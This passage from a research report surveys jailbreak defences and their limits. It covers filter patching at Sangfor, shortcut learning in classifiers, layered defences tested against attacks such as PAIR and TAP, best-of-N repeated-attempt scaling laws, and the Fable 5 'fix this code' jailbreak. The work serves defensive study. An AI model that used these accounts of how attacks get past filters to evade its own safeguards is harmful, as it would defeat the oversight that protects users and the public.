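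### Patching a commercial filter

A later system does much the same on live traffic. Ming, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear*, describe how the Chinese security company Sangfor has updated its commercial filter since April 2026. Staff confirm that a new threat is getting through and collect at least 30 examples. Language models then write about 4,000 training examples, half of them harmful and half harmless, and the system drops many that the current filter already handles with confidence. It then trains a new filter on the rest and on examples kept from earlier rounds, so that the new filter doesn't lose earlier fixes. A round takes 16 to 24 hours, with about two hours of human work, whereas patching by hand used to take 40 to 90 hours.

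In two months the system resolved 14 of 15 new threats. The exception was an attack in a language that is rare in training data. The models that wrote the training examples were weak in such languages too, so the patch failed twice and Sangfor's staff had to take over.

Ming and colleagues tested each version of the filter on six of the threats, including those it had not yet learned about, so their results show how much a patch for one threat helps against the others. They used the F1 score, which falls when the filter misses harmful requests or blocks harmless ones. A perfect score is 100.

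| Threat, in the order of patching | Original filter | Just before its own patch | Just after its own patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests in classical Chinese | 73 | 73 | 97 |
| Misinformation about territorial sovereignty | 22 | 25 | 99 |
| Misinformation that could cause physical harm | 61 | 70 | 99 |
| Help with gambling | 52 | 60 | 99 |
| Role-play | 84 | 87 | 98 |
| Requests in mathematical symbols | 58 | 69 | 97 |

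Five rounds of patches for other threats raised the filter's score on requests disguised in mathematical symbols only from 58 to 69. One round aimed at that disguise then raised it to 97. The patches did transfer to other attacks of the same type. After the patch for classical Chinese, the filter's score rose from 75 to 94 on a published attack that uses the same disguise but was not in the training data.

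Three of the six threats are new topics, such as gambling, which a filter could not be expected to learn about from practice with classical Chinese. The result for mathematical symbols is better evidence because it involved a new disguise for familiar harmful content. The tests cover only single requests and single exchanges. Some of the paper's authors work at Sangfor, which sells the filter.

Someone has to notice the threat before any of this can start. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) describes a filter that updates itself on prompts it flags as unfamiliar, without needing people to report them. When Ming and colleagues tried it on their six threats, it never reacted to the two misinformation threats, because those requests looked like ordinary text. Sangfor's system deliberately keeps a person involved in spotting threats, partly to make it harder for an attacker to feed it misleading examples.

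### What a filter learns from its examples

Patches are so specific partly because a filter can learn features of its training examples that are unrelated to harm. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) trained simple classifiers, similar to the probe in Anthropic's cascade, on the activations of several language models. The data were 105,000 prompts from 18 collections, some of attacks and some of harmless text.

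When the training and test prompts came from the same collections, the classifier for Llama 3.1 8B scored a random malicious prompt above a random harmless one 99.6% of the time. Fomin then left each collection out of the training data in turn and tested the classifier on the one left out. The figure fell to 91.2%, so the classifier put about one pair in eleven in the wrong order, instead of one in 250.

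Many of the collections contain only malicious prompts or only harmless ones, so a classifier can do well by recognising where a prompt came from. One of the harmless collections consists of office emails, so the classifier learns that anything laid out like an email is safe. Depending on the model, 28% to 44% of the most influential features Fomin examined were such shortcuts. Standard remedies, such as giving some training examples more weight, did not close the gap. A developer who patches a filter with examples from one attacker runs the same risk, because the filter may learn little beyond that attacker's phrasing.

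Finished filters can have the same problem. Qwen3Guard-8B, a filter from Alibaba, correctly classified 91.0% of prompts from published collections, but only 33.8% of 145 new prompts written for *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025). The published prompts were openly harmful, while the new ones placed harmful requests in a professional context. The filter may therefore have done worse partly because the new prompts were harder, not just because they were new.

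### Eight defences at once

A developer can also run several defences together and hope that each catches what the others miss. In *JailbreakRadar*, Chu, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested 17 attacks on nine models with 160 forbidden questions, then retested 16 of the attacks with eight defences in place. Five of the defences were filter models from OpenAI and Meta. The others were a reminder to the model to behave responsibly, a check for improbable strings of text, and a method that deletes parts of a prompt and checks what remains.

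The table gives the average attack success rates for nine of the attacks, as the share of questions that ended in a harmful answer:

| Attack | How it produces a prompt | No added defence | PromptGuard alone | All eight defences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAA | Refines a human-written template by random search | 87% | 0% | 0% |
| AutoDAN | Mutates human-written templates | 70% | 0% | 0% |
| AIM | Reuses a popular prompt from the internet | 62% | 0% | 0% |
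| GCG | Searches for a string of characters to append | 57% | 12% | 2% |
| Zulu | Translates the question | 30% | 29% | 4% |
| COLD | Searches for fluent text | 45% | 39% | 17% |
| PAIR | Has a language model keep rewriting the question | 64% | 56% | 16% |
| TAP | Does the same along several branches | 65% | 59% | 19% |
| DrAttack | Substitutes harmless-looking synonyms | 63% | 57% | 36% |

With no added defences, LAA was the most successful attack, but PromptGuard alone stopped it. According to Chu and colleagues, attacks that start from human-written templates are easy to detect because their prompts resemble each other and don't look like ordinary requests. The four attacks that stayed above 15% need no template, and their prompts are more varied and natural. The only common feature a filter could detect in them is the harmful intent, which the attacks are designed to hide.

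Filtering therefore changes which attacks account for the successes. If each of the 16 attacks gets equal weight, those four produced 29% of successes without added defences and 83% with all eight. The developer then has fewer successful attacks to learn from, and these have less in common, so they are less useful for designing the next patch.

The success rates that remain probably overstate the danger. The 160 questions include mild topics, such as political campaigning and using AI without disclosing it. Asking the questions directly, with no jailbreak or added defence, drew forbidden answers to 42% of them. On Llama 3.1, jailbreaks were usually less successful than plain questions on the milder topics, apparently because the model reacted to the jailbreak itself.

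The defence may also look better than it is, because Chu and colleagues measured how many attacks got through but not how many harmless requests the eight defences would block together. PromptGuard, which did much of the blocking, flagged every harmless request in the tests by Xin and colleagues, so this combination might be unusable in a real service.

### Old techniques in new combinations

Attackers can easily create many different attacks by combining existing techniques. An attacker can choose k of n techniques to use together in n!/(k!(n − k)!) ways. Fifty techniques make 1,225 pairs, 19,600 sets of three and 230,300 sets of four, and developers can't collect examples of them all.

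Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theoretical Game of Attacks via Compositional Skills*, treat this as a game between an attacker who looks for the weakest spot and a defender with a limited budget. In the simplest version, it costs one unit to block a combination completely, and this gives no protection against any other combination. If the attacker has a single goal, the defender's best plan is to spread the budget evenly. With a budget of c and N possible combinations, the attacker then succeeds with probability

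1 − c/N.

A defender who can block 50 attacks can stop all 50 techniques when the attacker uses them one at a time. If the attacker combines techniques in pairs, blocking 50 pairs still leaves the attacker a 96% chance of success. With sets of three, the chance is 99.7%.

These numbers depend heavily on the assumption that protection does not transfer. If a patch against one technique also blocked every combination that included it, fifty patches would be enough however many techniques the attacker combined. The evidence suggests that protection partly transfers. Several of the variants in the experiment by Peng and colleagues were combinations, such as the gradual approach over several messages with each message in code, and the retrained filter cut success on the variants by 93.6% on average. Wu and colleagues' general model includes a term for transfer, but the 1 − c/N result applies only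 when that term is zero.

Wu and colleagues point out that adding more techniques can also make the answers less useful to the attacker. This fits the large drop in accuracy that Cunningham and colleagues found when Claude Opus 4 had to work through disguised questions. An attacker could in theory choose from hundreds of thousands of combinations, but many will confuse the model as well as the filter.

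### Estimating what nobody has seen yet

A developer who has patched every known kind of attack would like to know how much is left. Alan Turing and his assistant I. J. Good worked on a problem of this form while breaking German ciphers in the Second World War, and their solution needs only a record of what has turned up so far. If a developer has logged N successful jailbreaks and sorted them into kinds, and N₁ of the kinds appear exactly once, then

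chance that the next success is of an unseen kind ≈ N₁/N.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the log has 200 successes and 30 kinds that appear only once. The estimate is 30/200, so about 15% of future successes will be of a kind not yet in the log. This works because each of those 30 successes would have been new to someone who had seen only the other 199, while the remaining 170 would each have matched a kind already seen.

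*STADS* (2018) applied the same estimate to fuzzing, which means testing software by feeding it large numbers of automatically generated inputs. A security researcher can use the estimate to judge how much risk remains when testing stops. *On the Impossibility of Learning the Missing Mass* (2015) reports that the estimate is reliable when there are many rare kinds, as there seem to be with jailbreaks, but can fail when rare kinds become scarce quickly. The paper also reports that no method works in every case.

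The estimate also depends on how the developer sorts the log. With seventeen categories, every category found among 200 successes might appear more than once, and the estimate would be zero. With thousands of narrow categories, it could be well over half. Neither result would be wrong, because "a new kind of attack" means something different under each scheme. A useful scheme groups attacks so that a patch for one works on the others in its category.

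The most important assumption is a stable attacker, which means that future successes come from the same mix of attacks as past ones. Suppose 4% of attempts get past a filter and the developer then blocks every known kind of attack perfectly. With a stable attacker, the 15% estimate implies a new success rate of 0.6%. But people whose attacks have stopped working will try something else, so more of their attempts will be of kinds the developer has not seen.

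Software testers have the same problem with fuzzing programs that use the results of earlier inputs to choose the next ones, much as an attacker would. *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* finds that estimators designed for purely random testing substantially understate the risk for these programs, because the chance of finding a particular error rises as the search goes on. An engineer who relied on those estimators might stop testing far too early. For jailbreaks, the 15% is therefore best read as a lower estimate of what remains once attackers start to react.

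### The suspension of Fable 5

Patches block the most legitimate requests when the attack looks like ordinary use. The jailbreak that led to the suspension of Fable 5 in June 2026 was an extreme example, because programmers make the same request every day.

Anthropic had released Fable 5 on 9 June together with Mythos 5, a version of the same underlying model with fewer safeguards for a small group of trusted security organisations. Amazon researchers then gave Fable 5 some software with known vulnerabilities and some in which they had planted new ones. When they asked it to review the code for security issues, it refused. When they asked it to "fix this code", it wrote repairs, which the researchers turned by hand, in several steps, into scripts for testing the repairs. This account comes from Katie Moussouris, the head of a security company, whom Anthropic had asked to review Amazon's report.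 Willison (2026) quotes her description, and Kahn (2026), in *‘Fix this code’*, gives more background.

Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the matter with the White House, and on 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to block all foreign nationals from using either model, including those who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. The company had no quick way to check nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone.

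The government gave national security as its reason. According to CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat*, officials concluded that if American researchers could jailbreak the model within days, so could foreign adversaries. The worry had some basis, since Anthropic itself describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities than all but the most skilled human experts, and only safeguards keep Fable 5 users from the same abilities. People familiar with Amazon's concerns told Axios (*Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders*, 2026) that Amazon was mainly worried about the model writing "proofs of concept", code that shows a flaw is real and that an attacker could build on.

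Anthropic replied that the jailbreak had not reached any of those abilities. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objects that the order contained no specific details and that the company had received only verbal evidence. It argues that if everyone had to withdraw a model over one narrow jailbreak, nearly all new releases would stop. Anthropic later found that even its small Claude Haiku 4.5 could reproduce the one exploit in Amazon's report.

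Many outside experts sided with the company. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, organised an open letter against the restrictions, which nearly 150 security leaders signed. The letter argued that other models, including Chinese ones, could do similar work. Moussouris went further and denied that the prompt was a bypass, because finding, fixing and testing flaws is what defenders most need from a model. According to Kahn, an unnamed official dismissed her as a "radical Democrat". Anthropic had chosen her as its reviewer, which is a reason for some caution, but her main point does not depend on her neutrality.

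By the usual definition, "fix this code" probably was a jailbreak. Fable 5 had refused to look for vulnerabilities when asked directly, but it had to find them to fix the code. As Kahn notes, an attacker could use the repairs to locate the flaws. But the prompt unlocked routine defensive work inside Anthropic's safety margin. The experts were really objecting that the filter should never have blocked such work.

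Moussouris predicted that the technique "cannot meaningfully be fixed" and that any attempt would make the model worse for defenders. She was partly right. Anthropic's new filter stops the technique in over 99% of cases, but it also produces more false positives, for which the company gives no figure. Sangfor's patches had done better on false positives. Its original filter blocked 67% of harmless role-play requests in testing, and the role-play patch cut this to under 2% while still catching nearly 98% of the harmful ones. That filter could learn to tell harmful role-play requests from harmless ones, but a defender and an attacker may both send "fix this code" with the same file attached.

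The 99% figure also applies only to the technique in Amazon's report. 0DIN, a company that catalogues jailbreaks, counted eleven techniques already in its collection that worked on Fable 5 within hours of its release. This suggests that other attacks worked at the time, but it is weak evidence of danger because 0DIN sells security services and does not say how serious the eleven were. The model's developer now keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days, partly to study successful jailbreaks, and has opened a programme for researchers to report them.

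On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a group of American organisations, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. According to Anthropic, researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had tested both the old and new safeguards and judged them extraordinarily strong. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote in a letter that Anthropic had agreed to look for and deal with security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the restrictions if the company failed to meet these commitments or if circumstances changed.

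## How small success rates grow over repeated attempts

An attacker whose request is blocked can send it again. Language models choose their words partly at random, so a model may refuse a request on one attempt and answer it on the next. Small changes in wording add more variation. Repetition can turn a success rate of 1% per attempt into near certainty or achieve very little, depending on how the chance of success varies across requests.

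### The arithmetic of trying again

Suppose that one attempt at a forbidden request succeeds with probability p, and that attempts are independent, so the result of one has no effect on the others. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, and k attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success is therefore

ASR@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is about 10% after ten attempts, 63% after a hundred and over 99.9% after a thousand. When the success rate per attempt, p, is small, an attacker needs about 3/p attempts for a 95% chance of at least one success. If a developer cuts p to a tenth, the attacker therefore needs about ten times as many attempts, which may be little trouble if a program sends them.

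A test normally covers many requests with different chances. If request i succeeds with probability pᵢ on each attempt, the average over n requests is

ASR@k = 1 − (1/n) · Σᵢ (1 − pᵢ)^k.

For k = 1 this is just the average of the pᵢ, which leaves open how much they vary. The table compares three invented tests, all with a single-attempt rate of 1%:

| Attempts per request | Every request has p = 1% | A tenth of requests have p = 10%, the rest have p = 0 | p follows a Beta(0.5, 49.5) distribution |
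|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 10% | 7% | 9% |
| 100 | 63% | 10% | 43% |
| 1,000 | nearly 100% | 10% | 78% |
| 10,000 | nearly 100% | 10% | 93% |

When all requests are equally hard, they all succeed within about a thousand attempts. When only a tenth of them can succeed at all, the overall success rate levels off at 10%. The last column uses a Beta distribution, a standard way to describe how a probability varies. With these parameters, about half the requests succeed less than once in 200 attempts, and about 8% succeed less than once in 10,000. The overall success rate keeps rising, but each further gain takes many more attempts than the one before.

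After ten attempts per request, a developer could hardly tell the three tests apart. After a thousand, one filter has still blocked every attempt on nine requests in ten, while another has failed at least once on almost all of them. A jailbreak success rate measured on single attempts, such as the 4.4% for Anthropic's first filters, is compatible with either outcome.

### Ten thousand attempts per request

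In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024), Hughes, Price and colleagues measured this growth on the leading models of the time. For each of 159 forbidden requests from HarmBench, a public collection, their program made random typographical changes and sent each version to the model, stopping at the first harmful answer or after 10,000 attempts. The program used no information about the model's internals. The researchers checked by hand every answer that their automatic judge flagged, and counted those that gave relevant information, even if it was incomplete.

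When each of the 159 requests was sent once, without changes, Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave a harmful answer to one of them (0.6%). With random changes, the rate rose to 41% after 100 attempts, 68% after 500 and 78% after 10,000, compared with 89% for GPT-4o and 50% for Gemini 1.5 Pro. A run with 100 attempts on GPT-4o cost only $9 and reached 50%.

Most of the gain on Claude came early. Going from 500 attempts to 10,000 added only ten percentage points, so the remaining requests must have been much harder than those that had already succeeded. The same requests tended to be hard on different models, with rank correlations mostly between 0.6 and 0.8, so part of the difficulty comes from the request itself.

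These experiments mostly tested how well models refuse on their own. Hughes and colleagues switched off Gemini's optional safety filter because, they reasoned, an attacker would do the same. They also tested two systems with extra defences. Their attack succeeded on 52% of requests to a Llama 3 model with "circuit breakers", a form of training that disrupts the model's internal processing of harmful content. It succeeded on 67% of requests to Cygnet, a protected model from the security company Gray Swan, after the researchers tuned the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a conversation. Both systems had done well against other attacks. Neither result shows how well a filter like Anthropic's would resist this one.

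Attackers can also succeed in fewer attempts by starting from a better prompt. Hughes and colleagues added a long preamble of examples in which a model complied with harmful requests. The preamble alone worked on only 6.3% of requests against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but combining it with the random changes cut the number of attempts needed to reach 74% from about 6,000 to 274. A technique that rarely works in a single-attempt test may still be valuable to someone who intends to repeat it.

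When Hughes and colleagues plotted the results on logarithmic scales, they found nearly straight lines for most models. That is the mark of a power law, here

−log(ASR@N) ≈ a · N^(−b),

where N is the number of attempts, and a and b are constants fitted to each model. Under a power law, every tenfold increase in attempts shrinks the left-hand side by the same factor. They fitted the line to the first 1,000 attempts and used it to predict the success rate after 10,000. For text attacks, the predictions were off by 4.4 percentage points on average, and they were consistently too low for the models that ended with the highest success rates.

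### How exponential curves add up to a power law

This result is odd because the formula for a single request does not produce a power law. The chance that all k attempts at a request fail is (1 − p)^k, which shrinks exponentially and eventually falls much faster than any power law. Schaeffer and colleagues went back to the jailbreak records and confirmed that each request followed its own exponential curve, and the power law appeared only in the average across requests.

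Researchers traced the power-law decline in the overall failure rate to requests whose success rate per attempt, p, is near zero. After k attempts, nearly all requests with p far above 1/k have succeeded at least once, and nearly all those with p far below 1/k have not. The share that has not yet succeeded is therefore roughly the share with p below 1/k. If that share shrinks like a power of 1/k, so does the overall failure rate, even though each request's probability of failing every attempt falls exponentially with k.

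Their theorem makes this exact. Suppose that for p close to zero, the density of requests with success rate p is approximately C · p^(b−1), for some positive constants C and b. Then for large k

−log(ASR@k) ≈ C · Γ(b) · k^(−b),

where Γ is the gamma function, which only contributes a constant here. To see where this comes from, replace (1 − p)^k with e^(−kp), which is nearly the same for small p, and average it over the density:

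∫ e^(−kp) · C · p^(b−1) dp = C · Γ(b) · k^(−b).

This gives the share of requests that still fail, 1 − ASR@k, which nearly equals −log(ASR@k) once the success rate is near 100%. Schaeffer and colleagues also prove the converse, that under mild conditions the density near zero must have this shape if the average follows a power law for large k.

The exponent b describes how the requests are distributed near a per-attempt success rate of zero. When b is small, many requests are almost impossible to break and the attacker progresses slowly. The Beta distribution in the table has b = 0.5, so at large k, halving the number of unbroken requests takes four times as many attempts, compared with twice as many if b were 1. The theorem's condition fails for Llama 3 8B, the model without a tail of hard requests, and its success rate did rise faster than a power law.

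The theorem describes the limit of very large k but doesn't specify how large k must be for the approximation to be accurate. It also assumes a smooth density of requests, whereas a real test has only a few hundred requests. Both gaps matter in the later disagreement about what happens over many attempts.

### Predicting a thousand attempts from a hundred

A developer who has tested each request 100 times could estimate its chance of succeeding at least once in k attempts by putting its observed success rate p into the formula 1 − (1 − p)^k. This would miss requests that succeed too rarely to show up in the tests, which matter when an attacker makes many more attempts. A request that failed all 100 times would get p = 0 and count as safe for any number of attempts, even though its true rate might be one in 300.

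Feng and colleagues instead assume that the success rates follow a Beta distribution, and estimate its two parameters, α and β, from the number of successes on each request. A request with no successes then counts as evidence of a low rate and not as proof of a zero. For large budgets, α plays the same role as b in the theorem. If n is the number of attempts in the test and N the number to be predicted, their preferred formula is

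1 − ASR@N ≈ (1 − ASR@n) · (n/N)^α.

If 40% of requests are still unbroken after 100 attempts, for example, and α is 0.5, then about 13% should be unbroken after 1,000.

A test of the Beta method covered the 159 HarmBench requests, three kinds of attack, two models (Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4.1 mini) and two automatic judges. From 100 attempts per request, the method predicted the success rate after 1,000 with an average error of 1.7 percentage points, compared with 12.0 for the obvious method. For random text changes against GPT-4.1 mini, the actual rate under one of the judges was 92.6%. The Beta method predicted 89.4% and the obvious method 77.2%. The worst of the twelve Beta predictions was six points too low.

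The method can also estimate how many attempts an attacker needs to reach a given success rate. Using a test with 200 attempts per request, it predicted that reaching 95% would take 466, 382 and 197 attempts in three cases. The actual numbers were 484, 320 and 223. A developer could use such estimates to work out roughly what an attack would cost.

Feng and colleagues also found that the ranking of attacks can change with the number of attempts. ADV-LLM, a language model trained to write text that an attacker appends to a request, succeeded more often than random text changes on a single attempt against GPT-4.1 mini. The random changes had overtaken it by 15 attempts, and by 1,000 attempts their success rate was 93%, compared with 75% for ADV-LLM. Developers who use single-attempt rates to decide which attack to patch first may be choosing the wrong one.

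*What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* (2026) shows that a test with n attempts per request can measure only the averages of p, p², and so on up to pⁿ. Adding more requests makes these averages more precise but doesn't add new ones. The success rate after more than n attempts also depends on higher powers of p, so any forecast of it rests partly on the assumed distribution. The three invented tests above are the extreme case, because one attempt per request gives only the average of p, which is 1% in all three.

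The Beta assumption also excludes requests that can never succeed, so it always predicts that the success rate will approach 100% with enough attempts. This would be badly wrong for a filter that blocks nine in ten requests no matter how often they are retried. Feng and colleagues mainly tested predictions up to ten times the original budget, where this flaw was unlikely to show.

Fitting a straight line to the logarithms, as Hughes and colleagues did, seems even less reliable. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) tested this method on AdvBench, another public collection of harmful requests, and on mathematics and programming problems. The lines often missed the true values, and some predicted success rates above 100%. The paper recommends fitting a Beta distribution and adjusting the number of attempts on each request as results come in, instead of giving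 every request the same number.

### The dispute over exponential growth

Three papers published in 2026 describe the curve in ways that seem incompatible. Feng and colleagues describe it as a power law with a fixed exponent. Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026) found in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models* that a strong enough attack switches the curve to exponential growth, meaning that the share of unbroken requests falls exponentially. Biroli (2026) argues in *Escaping Alignment* that there is no fixed exponent and attributes the switch to the small size of the test sets.

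Halder and colleagues compared plain requests with requests that also contained a string or template produced by one of two automated attacks, GCG and AutoDAN. In both cases they drew many answers to each prompt. Their formula for the share of requests that remain unbroken after k answers is, up to a constant,

k^(−ν) · e^(−μk).

The first factor is a power law like that of Schaeffer and colleagues. The second is an exponential whose decay rate, μ, depends on the safest requests. If some requests come arbitrarily close to perfect safety, μ is zero and only the power law is left. If even the safest request has some minimum chance of succeeding on each attempt, μ is above zero and the exponential factor eventually shrinks faster than the power law. With a minimum chance of 1%, the exponential factor would be 37% after 100 attempts and 0.004% after 1,000.

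On this account, a strong attack raises the average success rate and also gets rid of the nearly impossible requests that were slowing the attacker down. Llama 3.2 3B showed this pattern under attack, while a stronger OpenAI model, which Halder and colleagues call GPT-Turbo-4.5, stayed close to a power law. *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models* reports similar trends for models with 3 billion to 70 billion parameters and on both AdvBench and HarmBench. The paper also derives the two patterns from a model of disordered magnets, in which a short piece of attack text acts like a weak magnetic field and a long one like a strong field. The derivation shows that a simple system can produce both patterns, but it is little evidence of how a real language model works.

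Biroli tested five open-weight models with 3 billion to 9 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. The main experiments, on two Qwen models, used 400 AdvBench requests, with 100 random variations of each request and 300 answers per variation. A separate run used 10,000 variations with one answer each, to check predictions for large numbers of attempts.

For the smaller Qwen model, the measured exponent rose from about 0.1 at two attempts to above 2 at several hundred. Making ten times as many attempts would reduce the share of unbroken requests by only a fifth at an exponent of 0.1, but a hundredfold at an exponent of 2. A straight line fitted to the first few attempts will therefore underestimate how many requests the attacker breaks later. Biroli explains the rise by assuming that the logarithm of the success rate follows a bell curve across requests. Extremely hard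 requests are then rarer than a power law implies, so the exponent increases with the number of attempts.

Trained on up to 100 variations, Biroli's formula predicted the share of requests still unbroken at budgets up to 10,000 to within a factor of about 1.2 on average. The Beta method of Feng and colleagues was off by a factor of 1.7 on the smaller Qwen model and almost 2 on the larger. The difference is less important than these factors suggest. On the smaller model, the two methods were equally accurate up to about 300 attempts and differed only when the unbroken share had fallen below one in a thousand, which is less than one request in a set of 400.

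Biroli's explanation for the switch to an exponential curve is that any finite test has a hardest request. Once the attacker has made enough attempts to break all the others, the curve for the whole set is the curve for that one request, which is exponential. In the Beta example from the table, the hardest of 100 requests would typically succeed about once in 600,000 attempts, and the hardest of 10,000 about once in six billion. The switch should therefore come later in larger tests, and Biroli found that it did in random subsets of the 400 requests. If every request had the same minimum chance of success, the switch should come at about the same point regardless of test size.

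This is strong evidence about Biroli's own data, but weaker evidence against Halder and colleagues. They found exponential growth mainly when the prompt contained optimised attack text. Biroli used random variations, mostly noise added to the model's numerical representation of the prompt, and says that the theory does not cover attacks that improve step by step, such as GCG. Both could be right. A powerful attack may produce exponential growth by raising the success rate of every request, and a small test set may produce the same curve even when the attack has not done so. Repeating Halder and colleagues' experiments with much larger sets of requests would help to distinguish these explanations.

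There are other reasons not to apply Biroli's numbers to a commercial service. The models were small and had no separate filter, and Biroli tuned the strength of the noise so that typical success rates started between 1% and 5%. Most of the successes counted by the main automatic judge also failed a human check, although the formula still fit the results from a stricter judge. Under stricter judging, up to 43 of the 400 requests never succeeded. Forecasts for larger numbers of attempts depend on whether those 43 are impossible or just very hard, which the experiment could not determine.

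### Forecasting rare failures in a large deployment

A company about to release a model has a related problem. Its users will send millions of different prompts, most of them only once, and the company can test only a few thousand beforehand. If prompt i draws a harmful answer with probability pᵢ, the chance that at least one of n prompts does so is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ).

If each prompt has a 1 in 50,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, 100,000 prompts have an 86% chance of producing at least one. Testing only 1,000 such prompts would probably produce none.

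*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* describes a way to estimate such risks from a small test. It focuses on the most effective prompts, whereas the work on repeated attempts deals with the requests least likely to succeed. The researchers therefore measure each prompt's chance of producing harmful content, even when it is tiny, and study how the highest chance grows as they add more prompts.

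They use extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. For many distributions, the upper tail takes one of only three forms, whatever the rest of the distribution looks like. The researchers assume one of these, the Gumbel form, and proceed in steps. They convert each prompt's probability p into a score,

score = −log(−log p),

which spreads out the very small probabilities. They take the ten highest scores in the test and fit a straight line between each score and the logarithm of how rare it is. Extending the line gives the score that only one prompt in 100,000 should exceed, and converting it back gives the corresponding probability.

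To test the method, the researchers had a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without refusal training write 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They then used 100 to 1,000 of these to forecast how well the most effective prompt among 10,000 to 90,000 others would work. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and earlier versions of both that had not yet been trained as assistants. To save computing power, they mostly measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which can be calculated directly from a model's internal numbers.

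Of the forecasts from 900 prompts to 90,000, 86% came within a factor of ten of the true value, compared with 72% across the different test sizes. Some misses were very large, and the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. A simpler method, which fitted a curve to all the prompts rather than just the top ten, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 250. It also underestimated the risk, which is the worse mistake in a safety test, 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the extreme-value method.

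Forecasts of the chance of at least one failure in the whole deployment were somewhat more accurate. When forecasting from 1,000 prompts to as many as 500,000, the extreme-value method was off by a factor of about 20 on average, and the simpler method by a factor of about 300. These estimates are crude, but a crude estimate can be enough to distinguish a risk of one in a million from one in a hundred.

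A model can phrase useful instructions in many ways, so the probability that it gives them differs from the probability of one exact sentence. To account for this, the researchers ran a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, drawing at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 prompts and checking for a keyword specific to each substance. Forecasts of the worst prompt's success rate were off by a factor of only about 1.5. They were right 75% of the time about whether that prompt would succeed on more than half of its attempts. The probabilities were much larger in this test, which probably made them easier to forecast.

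The researchers also used the forecasts to choose which of two models should write attack prompts, a cheap one that could write many or an expensive one that wrote better ones. They picked the more effective option 63% of the time, compared with 54% if they had always chosen the model that won more often. When the options differed by more than a factor of a hundred, they were right 79% of the time.

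The forecasts assume that prompts in deployment come from the same source as those in the test. The researchers state that they did not study attackers who adapt to the model, and that the forecasts depend heavily on which ten prompts happen to score highest. They never forecast for more than 1,000 times as many prompts as the test used, because checking a forecast at the scale of a real service would have required generating millions or billions of prompts. A company could use the method to detect a rising risk when a test shows few or no failures, but it could not safely use the method to rule one out.

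### When attempts are not independent

All the formulas for repeated attempts assume that each attempt is a fresh draw. This assumption fails most simply when nothing changes between attempts. Developers can switch off most of the randomness in a model's answers, and an attacker who then sends an identical prompt 100 times has in effect made one attempt. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Depth, Not Breadth*, found that their own first experiment had counted 100 nearly identical answers as 100 attempts. They corrected the experiment and recommend that researchers always check how many of the answers are distinct.

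Changing the wording between attempts helps the attacker, because success depends partly on the wording. When Hughes and colleagues reused prompts that had succeeded once, the prompts worked again between 15% and 46% of the time, depending on the model, far more often than new random variations did. Attempts with the same wording therefore tend to succeed or fail together. With 500 attempts per request on GPT-4o, randomly changed prompts succeeded on 56% of requests, 22 times the rate for unchanged prompts. Biroli's formula accounts for this by treating the number of variations and the number of answers per variation separately. The first few answers to each variation help about as much as the same number of new variations, but further answers add less and less.

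Filters create another kind of dependence. Zhang and colleagues compared two defences for Gemma 2 9B, using 100 HarmBench requests and one fixed disguise that they sent 100 times for each request. The first defence, SAGE, tells the model to assess the request before answering it. The second is Llama Guard, run as a separate filter. The last column shows what the formula would predict if every request had the same chance of success:

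| Defence | Attempts stopped | Requests that succeeded within 100 attempts | Prediction if all requests were equally hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAGE | 99.8% | 12 of 100 | 18 of 100 |
| Llama Guard | 95.6% | 10 of 100 | 99 of 100 |

SAGE let through far fewer single attempts than Llama Guard, but slightly more requests succeeded against it at least once. With SAGE, the model makes the safety decision as part of its answer, so the decision is partly random and each attempt gives the attacker another chance. Llama Guard gives the same verdict on the same prompt every time, so repeating a blocked prompt could not help. All its failures fell on ten requests, which must have succeeded on about 44% of their attempts. This is close to the hypothetical test in which a tenth of the requests can succeed and the rest never do.

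A fixed verdict protects the model only while the attacker keeps sending the same text. In another experiment, on Llama 3.1 8B, varying the wording of a disguised request raised the number that got past a separate filter from 13 to 57 out of 100. SAGE did well on that model against random variations alone, which succeeded on 3% of requests in 100 attempts, and against the disguise alone, which succeeded on 4.7% of single attempts. But repeating the disguise 100 times succeeded on 67% of requests. Only 24 of those 67 requests produced an answer with practically useful details, so the 67% figure overstates the damage, but a developer who had tested random variations and the disguise separately would still have badly underestimated the risk.

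Zhang and colleagues recommend that developers put the safety decision in a separate filter whose verdict does not vary. They did not measure how much this would slow the system down or how many harmless requests it would block. Anthropic's filters are already separate from the model's own refusals, but they also score the answer, which changes from one attempt to the next. An attacker who resends the same request may therefore get a different result, even if the filter always scores the same text the same way.

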